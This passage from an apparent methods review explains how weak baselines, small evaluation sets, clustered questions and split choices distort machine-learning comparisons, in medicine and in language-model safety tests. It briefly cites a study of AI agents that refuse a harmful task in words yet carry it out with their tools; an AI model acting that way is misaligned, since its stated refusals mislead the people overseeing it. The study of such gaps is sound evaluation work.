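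*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) is the most careful comparison with regression, and it concerns calibration. The study simulated patients whose true risks were known and published its analysis plan before the main run. It compared three pretrained models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression in 48 main scenarios. Each pretrained model's average error in predicted risk was equivalent to regression's in 40 to 44 scenarios, depending on the model. However, the margins for "equivalent" were so wide that in 12 scenarios even a perfect model would have counted as no better than regression. The pretrained models had a clear advantage only with 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, which is about six events. TabICLv2 was worse than regression in the four scenarios with 3,000 patients and the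 same outcome rate.

Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random, with up to 30 predictors instead of eight. Each pretrained model was clearly better than regression in 25% to 38% of the scenarios it ran on, mostly those with few patients and many predictors. None was clearly worse in any scenario. In real data from a stroke trial, TabPFN-3.5's average error was 0.024 lower than regression's with 200 patients, but the two were practically equal with 3,000.

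These results reverse the older rule for pretrained models, one kind of flexible model. Their advantage over regression is largest in the smallest samples and shrinks as the data grow. But a small sample is still a poor basis for a prediction model. Even with 3,000 patients and an outcome rate of 10% or 30%, regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 met Ebrahim's basic standard for calibration in only 63% to 83% of samples.

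### Does data quality matter more than the model?

Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about the choice of model and more about the quality of their data, such as its accuracy and completeness. Their article is an opinion piece without new data, but later studies allow a partial test of this claim.

In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues (2026) followed 13,519 men for ten years. Regularised logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees all had an AUC of about 0.77. Adding records of prescriptions and medical services to the survey answers raised the AUC by 0.050, far more than any change of method did. This only partly supports Hu and colleagues, because it shows the value of more information rather than more accurate information. Some of the gain may also be an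 artefact, because the researchers counted a man as hypertensive once he collected a prescription for hypertension, and men who see doctors often are more likely to get one.

Ebrahim's study supports them on another point, the match between the training data and the patients the model will be used on. In one test, 80% of the training patients had the outcome but only 55% of the new patients did. Every method's predictions were off by 0.20 to 0.22 on average. Recalibrating them on 500 local patients cut the error to between 0.014 and 0.023, while switching methods made almost no difference.

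The choice of model can matter just as much when the relations are complex enough. On Silvey and Liu's breast-tumour data, replacing regression with a random forest raised the AUC by 0.098, about twice the gain from the Australian records, although the tumour data are artificial. Researchers could test this directly by adding errors and gaps to an accurate dataset and comparing the loss in performance with the effect of switching methods.

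## How does a weak baseline make a method look better?

A new method's lead is its score minus the baseline's, so the lead grows if the baseline's score is too low. Researchers weaken the comparison, often without meaning to, when they leave the baseline out, do not tune it, give it fewer inputs than the new method, prepare its inputs badly, or copy its score from an older paper.

### One dataset, five misleading leads

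Suppose 600 people with flu see a doctor, and a hospital wants to predict who will need a bed. There are 200 five-year-olds, 200 forty-year-olds and 200 seventy-five-year-olds, and half of each group is short of breath. Each cell below shows how many out of 100 patients need a bed.

| | Age 5 | Age 40 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of breath | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Not short of breath | 20 | 10 | 20 |

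A neural network that learns these risks exactly has an AUC of 0.738, the highest possible with these two predictors. Logistic regression can match it if the analyst adds a squared term for age, which lets the risk be high at both ends of life. The two methods are equally good here, but a paper could report any of these leads:

| What the researchers do with the regression | Its AUC | Network's lead |
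|---|---|---|
| Add a squared term for age | 0.738 | 0 |
| Leave age as a straight line (no tuning) | 0.701 | 0.037 |
| Enter age as "under 65" or "65 and over" (bad preparation) | 0.720 | 0.018 |
| Withhold shortness of breath (fewer inputs) | 0.573 | 0.165 |
| Copy the AUC from an old study of forty-year-olds | 0.700 | 0.038 |
| Leave the regression out | none | 0.238 over guessing |

A regression that fits age as a straight line gives it a weight of zero, because the high risks in children and in old people cancel out. It then ranks patients by their breathing alone. Splitting age at 65 puts children in the same group as forty-year-olds. The copied score comes from a good regression, but the patients in it were all the same age, so age could not help rank them.

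The sizes of these leads are specific to the invented data. Checking the five items Christodoulou and colleagues used would reveal the withheld predictor. It would also reveal that age was split at 65 if only the regression was given the split, but not that age was modeled as a straight line.

### Untuned and copied baselines

*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examined a popular test in which a program predicts how users will rate films. The score is the typical size of the error, so lower is better. A standard baseline is matrix factorization, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. For five years, papers had reported its error as 0.803 to 0.826. Rendle and colleagues reran it with a careful setup and got 0.772. The error of a Bayesian version fell from 0.820 to 0.763,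 level with the best new method published on this test.

Many of the earlier papers had reported statistically significant differences, but a significance test measures how much scores vary within one setup and cannot show that the setup is poor.

Weak baselines persist in other fields too. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected papers on machine learning for networks of connected items. In 67.1% of them, the score reported for at least one method was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method.

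Tuning a baseline better does not always erase a new method's lead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms that adjust a language model's weights during training. Inventors of new algorithms had often claimed they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. But tuning a single setting in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. After Wen and colleagues tuned all the algorithms thoroughly, the best were still up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models, and about 1.1 times as fast on the largest they tried. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents tried to improve on 20 published baselines, ten of which the original researchers had already tuned. When the agents could only tune, they achieved a small part of the gain they made when they could change anything.

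Choosing the wrong baseline can matter as much as failing to tune it. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with machine learning than with standard methods. They judged the baseline weak in 60 of them (79%). Some papers compared a fast but imprecise network with a slow, very precise program that could have run faster at lower precision. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the baseline did better in seven. Papers with strong baselines also tended to report smaller gains, a pattern similar to the one in the medical review.

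### Five medical papers, re-examined

In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) did something similar for medicine. They defined a strong baseline as a model that practitioners can interpret directly, tuned for the task (for instance with curved terms and interactions) and scored with measures that reflect clinical use. They picked five well-cited papers with accessible data and built such baselines for four of them.

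| Task | Flexible model | Its score | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive COVID-19 test | Boosted trees | AUC 0.91 | Slightly lower |
| Heart disease, Cleveland patients | Transformer | Accuracy 90% | 87% |
| Heart disease, patients elsewhere | Transformer | AUC 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Death within 90 days of stomach-cancer surgery | Combination of several models | AUC 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Death from COVID-19 | Autoencoder | AUC about 0.70 | About 0.83 |

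The paper on COVID-19 tests had no baseline. Its predictors were all yes-or-no items, such as fever and cough, so there were no curved relationships for the decision trees to model. The trees could have outperformed regression only by modeling interactions between predictors, and these evidently added little.

The heart-disease paper compared its transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, mainly with other neural networks and reported an accuracy of 96%. Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt the transformer and got 90%. The original test set had about 30 of the 303 patients, so if Wolfrath and colleagues used the same split, their transformer classified about one more patient correctly than regression did. On patients from other places, regression had the higher accuracy and AUC.

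In the surgery study, the complex model still performed slightly better than the simpler one. The original researchers had reported only their best model, so readers could not see how little the added complexity had improved performance.

Regression clearly outperformed the published method only in predicting deaths from COVID-19. That method was an autoencoder, a network that learned what survivors look like and flagged patients who did not fit. Only 1.83% of the patients had died, and the original baselines did not adjust for how rare deaths were. Wolfrath and colleagues gave deaths more weight when fitting their regression, which detected about 1.5 times as many deaths as the autoencoder. They present this as the benefit of a properly built baseline, but the weighting probably explains only part of it. Extra weight mainly raises all the predicted risks together, so more patients exceed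 a cut-off, but an unweighted regression might have had a similar AUC. The two AUCs also come from different test patients, and the weighted model would need recalibration before a doctor could use its probabilities.

The fifth paper describes a contest to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The winning team had an AUC of 0.868 in cross-validation, but all of the top five teams scored below zero on the organisers' measure of clinical usefulness at a hospital whose data they had never seen. Wolfrath and colleagues suspect that simpler models would have performed better there. They could not test this because the organisers never released that hospital's data.

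### Baselines written by a language model

Five hand-picked papers cannot show how common the problem is. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to predict, for example, how well a compound dissolves or how tightly a drug binds to a protein.

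Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the baselines. It received the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers. For each attempt it wrote one script, which could run once, for up to 30 minutes, on four ordinary processors. It had no access to the web or to pretrained networks. Ellington and colleagues made five attempts per task and compared the results with the published scores by a measure they call simple baseline strength:

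strength = (baseline − trivial) / (new method − trivial)

"Trivial" is the score of a predictor that learns almost nothing, such as one that always predicts the average outcome. Suppose the trivial predictor has an AUC of 0.50, the baseline 0.785 and the new method 0.80. The baseline improves on the trivial predictor by 0.285 and the new method improves on it by 0.30, so the baseline's strength is 0.285/0.30, or 0.95. A strength of 1 means the baseline matches the new method.

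The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The typical baseline matched or beat the published score on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the gain on six. All six involved raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms, although the baselines did well on some other tasks of this kind.

A baseline with a strength of 0.95 can still have a much larger error than the published method. In one task, on the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error was 11.2 and the published method's was 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 0.95 would have an error of about 0.80, about three times that of the published method. Strength also depends on the choice of trivial predictor. If the trivial predictor in the example above had an AUC of 0.70, the strength would fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

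Many of the study's "simple" baselines were also more complex than a regression. The instructions asked for a "reasonable" baseline, and of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks. The study therefore shows how well quick, standard work can do, but gives much less evidence about whether a regression would have been enough.

Ellington and colleagues left out the other 23 of the 180 attempts, which produced no score because the script crashed. Counting them as zero would lower the mean to 79.6% and leave the median unchanged. For at least 23 tasks, the notes that the language model read also included the published score. This did not reveal any test answers, and the researchers found no script in the main experiment that used that score. The model may, however, have been trained on the papers or their data.

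Ellington and colleagues also did not rerun the published methods. For 13 tasks, they compared a baseline's score on one split with a single published figure for several splits, so a narrow win for the baseline is weak evidence that it is better. On the other hand, the half-hour budget may understate how strong the baselines can be. In a separate test on nine tasks, a five-hour budget raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96, though with so few tasks the difference could be chance. Ellington and colleagues suggest using such baselines to aid peer review.

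### A dispute about single cells

Biologists can turn genes up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting the results of such experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models against very crude alternatives in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

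Their first test used experiments that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. The main baseline simply added up the effects of the two genes:

activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is normally 5 and rises to 7 after A and to 6 after B, the baseline adds the two increases and predicts 8 for the pair. It uses no data on pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a larger error. By design, this baseline cannot find interactions, meaning pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. But no deep-learning model was better at finding them than a second baseline, which always predicted no change.

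In the other test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even the average of the training results. A linear model first trained on similar experiments in another type of cell consistently did best.

The original papers included baselines, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think some were too easy to beat. One was not designed to predict the effects of unseen genes. A linear model in another paper was apparently set up so that it predicted no change for any unseen gene. Checking only that the paper included a linear baseline would not have revealed this problem.

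Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly ran the deep-learning models with default settings, which could have put the models at a disadvantage. To guard against this, they asked the models' developers to check the code. One team's correction made its model worse, so the researchers kept the original version.

The most serious objection is that a model can score well on common measures by predicting an average response, because cells with an altered gene differ from normal cells in ways that have little to do with which gene was altered (*AI for Biologists*, 2026). *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* compared 13 measures on 14 datasets. Deep-learning models beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes the additive baseline, on the measures that best separated good predictions from uninformative ones.

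Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, respond that every measure has drawbacks. For example, scoring only the genes that changed most does not penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question open and advises choosing the measure by the intended use. The baselines exposed a weakness in the earlier evidence but did not settle whether the models are useful.

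### When is a baseline strong enough?

A reasonable standard is to give the baseline and the new method equal effort and equal information, including knowledge of the task as well as the inputs. A critic can always ask for a stronger baseline, since nobody can prove that a baseline is as good as it could be, but if that were enough to dismiss a result, no new method could pass. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) supports the equal-effort part of this standard, advising researchers to optimise every model to the same degree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that they should state the budget, for example 30 tuning runs for each method.

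A critic who spends 500 runs improving the baseline also has to give the new method 500 runs. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own result, since the newer recommendation methods might also have improved with more careful tuning.

Researchers comparing methods have to decide what to make equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested Muon, a newer algorithm for training neural networks. Muon did better than its rival when both had the same amount of data, but when both had the same amount of time, the winner depended on details such as model size. Comparisons also need enough tuning runs. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) recommends 25 to 50 as a compromise, and found that the ranking of methods could still change after their best scores had nearly levelled off.

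The inventor of a method knows it far better than the rival methods, so giving each method the same number of runs does not guarantee equal effort. In a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations, where a difference of 0.01 counted as large, skilled teams took months to reduce the error of plain matrix factorization from about 0.93 to 0.90. A newcomer who tries a few standard settings is unlikely to match that. Researchers can easily remedy this by asking someone who knows the baseline to check the setup, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did for the models they criticised.

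Information about the task can affect a baseline's strength even more than tuning. One of Ellington and colleagues' tasks was to predict finger forces from nerve and muscle recordings, and the notes specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement. The baseline's strength was 1.01 with the notes and 0.15 without them.

Tests of safety methods should also put as much effort into tuning the baseline as the new method. A researcher who tries 50 strengths of a steering vector should try a comparable number of wordings for the written instruction used as a baseline. A probe on raw activations should get the same labelled examples and tuning as a detector built on a sparse autoencoder. Weak baselines have also been a problem in sparse autoencoder research. Unequal comparisons can put the new method at a disadvantage too. Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN with the best of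 12 rivals, which favoured the rivals.

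## How large must an evaluation set be?

Even when two methods get equal tuning and equal information, one can score higher because the evaluation set happens to suit it. These chance differences are larger in small sets. Reliably distinguishing an AUC of 0.83 from one of 0.80 takes roughly 400 positive and 400 negative examples at best, and often more than 1,000 of each.

### The margin of error of an AUC

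The standard error is the typical distance between a method's score on one evaluation set and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For an AUC of A on P positive and N negative examples, researchers often use a formula by Hanley and McNeil:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and Q₂ the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If A is 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the part in square brackets comes to 4.95. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.045. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.09, either way.

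| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

The expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a typical pattern of scores, which real data never match exactly. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, compared their results with those of a method that uses every individual score. The two methods agreed closely across 40 drug-discovery datasets and differed most on the two with the fewest positives (8 and 16).

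The Mayo model's AUC of 0.80 on 210 evaluation patients had a margin of error of about 0.08, if 23% of them had cancer. Studies in the 2019 review often had margins nearly as wide. A study with the review's median figures (1,250 patients, 18% with the outcome) that held back 30% of its patients for evaluation would have about 68 patients with the outcome in its evaluation set, and a margin of about 0.07 around an AUC of 0.80. These margins cover only the chance variation in which patients are in the evaluation set, and don't include the changes to the model that a new split or seed would cause.

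### Two methods on the same examples

It is tempting to compare two AUCs by checking whether their intervals overlap. This is too strict when both methods face the same examples, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores and may barely change the difference. The standard error of the lead should take this into account:

SE of the lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two scores, or how closely they would rise and fall together across evaluation sets. If the methods are tested on different examples, r is 0. The table gives the 95% interval for the lead when one method scores 0.83 and the other 0.80.

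| Evaluation set | Different examples | Same examples, r = 0.5 | Same examples, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 positives, 50 negatives | −0.089 to 0.149 | −0.054 to 0.114 | −0.024 to 0.084 |
| 500 positives, 500 negatives | −0.007 to 0.067 | 0.003 to 0.057 | 0.013 to 0.047 |

With 50 of each, the lead could be due to chance in all three cases. With 500 of each, it is distinguishable from zero only if the methods are tested on the same examples. When r is 0.8, the two methods' separate intervals still overlap (0.77 to 0.83 and 0.80 to 0.86), although the lead is three and a half times its standard error. Readers cannot calculate r from two published AUCs, so researchers have to publish either the score for each example or the interval for the lead.

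The same formula applies to other scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for tests of language models, recommends a paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. In *PaperCritic* (2026), a small language model trained to judge whether scientific papers are sound scored 45.1 on 100 test papers, while a much larger model scored 39.3. Treating the two scores as independent would give the 5.8-point difference a margin of error of about 8 points. The paired interval is narrower, from −0.75 to 12.6, but it still includes zero.

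An interval that just excludes zero is also a poor target when planning an evaluation set, because a second set of the same size would give a significant lead only about half the time. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many examples are needed to detect a true lead four times out of five. They assumed a baseline AUC of 0.80, equal numbers of positives and negatives, and both methods tested on the same people. For continuous scores, a lead of 0.02 requires 909 positives and 909 negatives if the two methods' scores are strongly correlated, and 2,807 of each if the correlation is weak. A lead of 0.04 requires 225 to 693 of each. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so a lead of 0.03 would require about 400 to 1,250 of each.

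### Why the rarer class matters most

When both classes are reasonably large, the Hanley-McNeil formula splits into a part for the positives and a part for the negatives:

SE² ≈ A²(1 − A) / ((1 + A) × P) + A(1 − A)² / ((2 − A) × N)

At an AUC of 0.80, the variance of the estimated AUC is 0.071/P + 0.027/N, where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. Adding negatives reduces only the second term. With 50 positives, the standard error stays above 0.037 however many negatives the researcher adds. A set of 100 positives and 100 negatives gives a more precise AUC than one with 50 positives and 1,000 negatives.

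*The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* reports a study of whether a blood test could identify patients with acute lung failure who would recover quickly. The researchers used the full formula to check their sample size. They expected about 41 patients who would recover quickly, 152 who would not, and an AUC of 0.75, which gives a standard error of 0.047. Doubling the number who recovered quickly would have reduced the standard error to 0.035, whereas including ten times as many of the other patients would have reduced it only to 0.045.

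A detector's catch rate is measured only on positives, so its uncertainty depends on how many the evaluation set contains. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that spot invented citations, the confidence interval for a catch rate of 90% is 74% to 98% with 30 invented citations of a given type, and 55% to 99.8% with ten. The uncertainty of the false-alarm rate depends on the number of negatives in the same way. Three false alarms on 300 harmless prompts give a measured rate of 1%, but the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%. An operator who needs a rate of 1% therefore cannot confirm it with a few hundred prompts.

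Sometimes a safety test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A model that refuses all of 100 harmful requests may still comply with up to 3% of such requests. If a rival model complies with two out of 100, that is very weak evidence that it is less safe. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker who keeps trying new wordings until one works. The requests must also differ from one another, because 3,000 variants of one request are much weaker evidence than 3,000 unrelated requests.

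### Small training sets and small evaluation sets

A model trained on too few patients is likely to be poor, and a large evaluation set would reveal this. But if the evaluation set has too few patients, even a good model's score is unreliable.

Medical studies often have both problems. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 that built prediction models with machine learning. It used a checklist called PROBAST to assess the main model from each study and 19 external validations, 171 analyses in all. It judged 148 of these (87%) to be at high risk of bias, for reasons that also included missing data and poor checks for overfitting.

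The reviewers found that 85 of the 152 models (56%) were trained with fewer than ten events per candidate predictor, which is a low minimum for flexible models. Eight of the 19 external validations had fewer than 100 events, the minimum the reviewers accepted, and three more could not be judged from the information reported. Even 100 events is not many for comparing methods, because at an AUC of 0.80 the margin of error is at least 0.05, however many patients without the outcome are included.

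*Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found much the same for cancer models published in 2019. The reviewers rated the development of 84% of models at high risk of bias. Among models that also had an external validation, they rated that validation at high risk for 51%.

Newer reviews show little sign that practice has improved. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, from 2026, rated 64 of 84 studies (76%) at high risk of bias in development and 50 in evaluation. Two other 2026 reviews, *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* and *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, found a high risk of bias in the analysis of every study. In *Machine Learning for the Early Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia*, a 2025 review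 of models for a complication of brain haemorrhage, most models fell short of the required sample size. The reviewers required more than 20 events per predictor in training and more than 100 events in a separate validation set.

These figures do not measure a trend, because each newer review covers a single medical problem, may include old studies, and may use stricter criteria than the 2021 review. Measuring a trend would require repeating the 2021 review on recent papers with the same criteria.

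### Error bars for language models

Many tests of language models produce a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, instead of an AUC. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that succeeds on 80% of 100 questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 88%.

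To plan a comparison of two models, Miller uses

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the gap to detect four times out of five and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. Miller's example, a gap of 3 points, comes to 969 questions. The example contains an arithmetic slip, and with its stated correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, the answer should be about 730. But it also assumes that the researcher can read off each model's exact chance of success on every question. If each model simply answers every question once, right or wrong, the number rises to about 3,600.

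**Related questions.** The formulas above assume that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one text or use several versions of one problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for this. A rough rule is that m questions from each source multiply the standard error by

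√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect on school maths problems built from templates, each with many versions that differ in their details. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the draw had ten versions of each of ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. With ρ at 0.74, the rule implies that those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Clustering mattered much less on a set of programming tasks, where ρ was about 0.04 for tasks from the same software project.

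A safety test that inserts ten harmful requests into each of ten jailbreak templates has the same structure as the maths problems, although its ρ may be quite different. Medical data can also have this structure, as when one patient contributes several lesions. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley-McNeil formula may underestimate the error in that case.

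Miller proposes a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations within each group of questions. This works poorly with only a few groups, because they provide little information about how much groups differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from separate templates and widened the intervals accordingly. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

**Repeated answers.** A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers often ask it more than once. This reduces the noise from the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Ten answers to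 each of 100 questions are therefore much less informative than one answer to each of 1,000 questions. A researcher who asks 100 questions ten times each and uses 1,000 as the sample size will get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether AI agents that refuse a harmful task in words also avoid carrying it out with their tools. The researchers had about 252 trials for each model and condition, but these were three runs each of about 84 set-ups. They calculated that they could detect no gap smaller than 10 to 13 points, and noted that their test did not account for the similarity between runs of the same set-up. When they kept one run per set-up, 13 of their 16 significant differences remained significant.

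The usual formula also fails when a test has few questions or the score is close to 0% or 100%. A model that answers all of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its score were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. This error is small compared with the one caused by related questions, but it is larger in smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, which includes the true rates under which the observed score would not be surprising, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

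Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every size they tried. They agree with Miller that the usual formula works for thousands of independent questions.

### How often do safety papers report intervals?

There seems to be no exact count of how many safety benchmarks report confidence intervals. The closest is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks. It found that they typically report a score without a confidence interval, although 94% acknowledge uncertainty in some form. In 79%, the main or only measure is a pass-or-fail rate, for which an interval is easy to calculate.

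Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found a similar gap between what papers discuss and what they quantify. Nine of ten alignment papers substantively discussed their limitations, but a separate audit of eight papers found almost no quantified statements of remaining risk. Both samples are very small, so the estimates are imprecise. For example, none of the ten papers cited an independent check of its main claim, but Navaie's interval for that share runs from 0% to 27.8%.

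Individual papers vary widely in how they report uncertainty. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, states in its checklist that it reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful requests spread over several messages, gives an interval for every score and accounts for related test cases in its overall average. It used 3,738 test conversations, and on one model the new method's average lead over the strongest baseline was almost nine times the margin of error.

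## How much can the split, the seed and selective choice change a result?

In small studies, a different split or seed can shift a score by 0.05 or more, and reporting the best of ten equally good variants can add about 0.07 to an AUC. The confidence intervals discussed so far do not account for either effect.

### One split of 336 relatives

Patients in intensive care often cannot decide about their own treatment, so a relative decides for them and may later regret the choice. Gong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients*, followed 336 such relatives at a Chinese hospital, of whom 165 had high regret six months later. They compared four methods for predicting high regret, using 70% of the relatives for training and 30% for evaluation.

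| Method | AUC in training | AUC in evaluation | 95% interval in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.780 | 0.875 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Support vector machine | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.979 | 0.781 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.722 | 0.62 to 0.82 |

XGBoost's fall from 0.999 to 0.722 is a typical sign of overfitting, and Gong and colleagues also explain it that way. They add that 235 training cases are few for a method that combines many trees, and that the predictors seemed to have simple effects, so there was little complex structure for a flexible model to fit.

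Regression's AUC probably rose because the relatives in the evaluation set happened to be easy to rank. Overfitting cannot explain the rise, because a model should on average do slightly worse on new people than on the people it was fitted to. Judging by the reported intervals, the rise of 0.095 has a standard error of about 0.046, and a rise that large would occur in roughly one random split in 50. The regression's true AUC at this hospital is probably nearer to 0.80 than to 0.875.

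An easy evaluation set would normally raise all four methods' scores and leave their ranking much the same, but Gong and colleagues seem to have used two different splits. The error rates they report for regression and the random forest match an evaluation set of 47 relatives with high regret and 54 without, while those for XGBoost and the support vector machine match a set of 49 with and 51 without. XGBoost may also have had more inputs. The paper lists the same five predictors for all four methods, but its analysis of XGBoost also ranks age, education and diagnosis.

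Regression's lead over XGBoost is about two and a half times its standard error, so XGBoost probably did worse on these data. Its lead over the support vector machine is only about one standard error and could easily reverse with another split.

### Why ten splits are not ten experiments

One remedy is to split the data again at random, retrain and score both methods, and repeat ten times or more. Cross-validation is similar but uses test sets that do not overlap. Averaging the scores over splits makes the result depend much less on one lucky split.

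The precision of the average is harder to estimate because the ten results come from the same patients and so aren't independent. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation divided by √10, assumes that they are. When 80% of the data go into training, any two training sets share about 80% of their patients, and any two evaluation sets share about 20%. In ten-fold cross-validation, the evaluation sets have no patients in common, but any two training sets share 89%. If the patients as a group are unusual, every split will be affected. The formula also implies, absurdly, that a researcher could make the standard error as small as they liked by running more splits, without collecting data on any new patients.

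Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. Suppose a researcher makes J random splits, with n₁ training and n₂ evaluation examples in each, and finds that method A's lead over B has variance s² across the splits. Then

simple variance of the average lead = s² / J

corrected variance = (1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²

The extra term comes from the correlation ρ between the results of two splits. If a single result has variance σ², the average of J results has variance σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The observed variance s² underestimates σ² because correlated results lie close together, and on average it equals (1 − ρ)σ². Substituting s²/(1 − ρ) for σ² gives an estimated variance for the average of (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) × s². Because ρ cannot be estimated from a single dataset, Nadeau and Bengio set it equal to the share of the data used for evaluation, which turns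 ρ/(1 − ρ) into n₂/n₁.

For ten random 80/20 splits, the correction multiplies s² by 1/10 + 20/80 = 0.35 instead of 0.10, which makes the standard error about 1.9 times as large. Suppose A's AUC is on average 0.020 higher than B's, with a standard deviation of 0.025 across the ten splits. The simple 95% interval is 0.002 to 0.038, which suggests a real advantage, but the corrected interval is −0.013 to 0.053, which includes zero. Running 100 splits would help only a little, because the factor cannot fall below 0.25.

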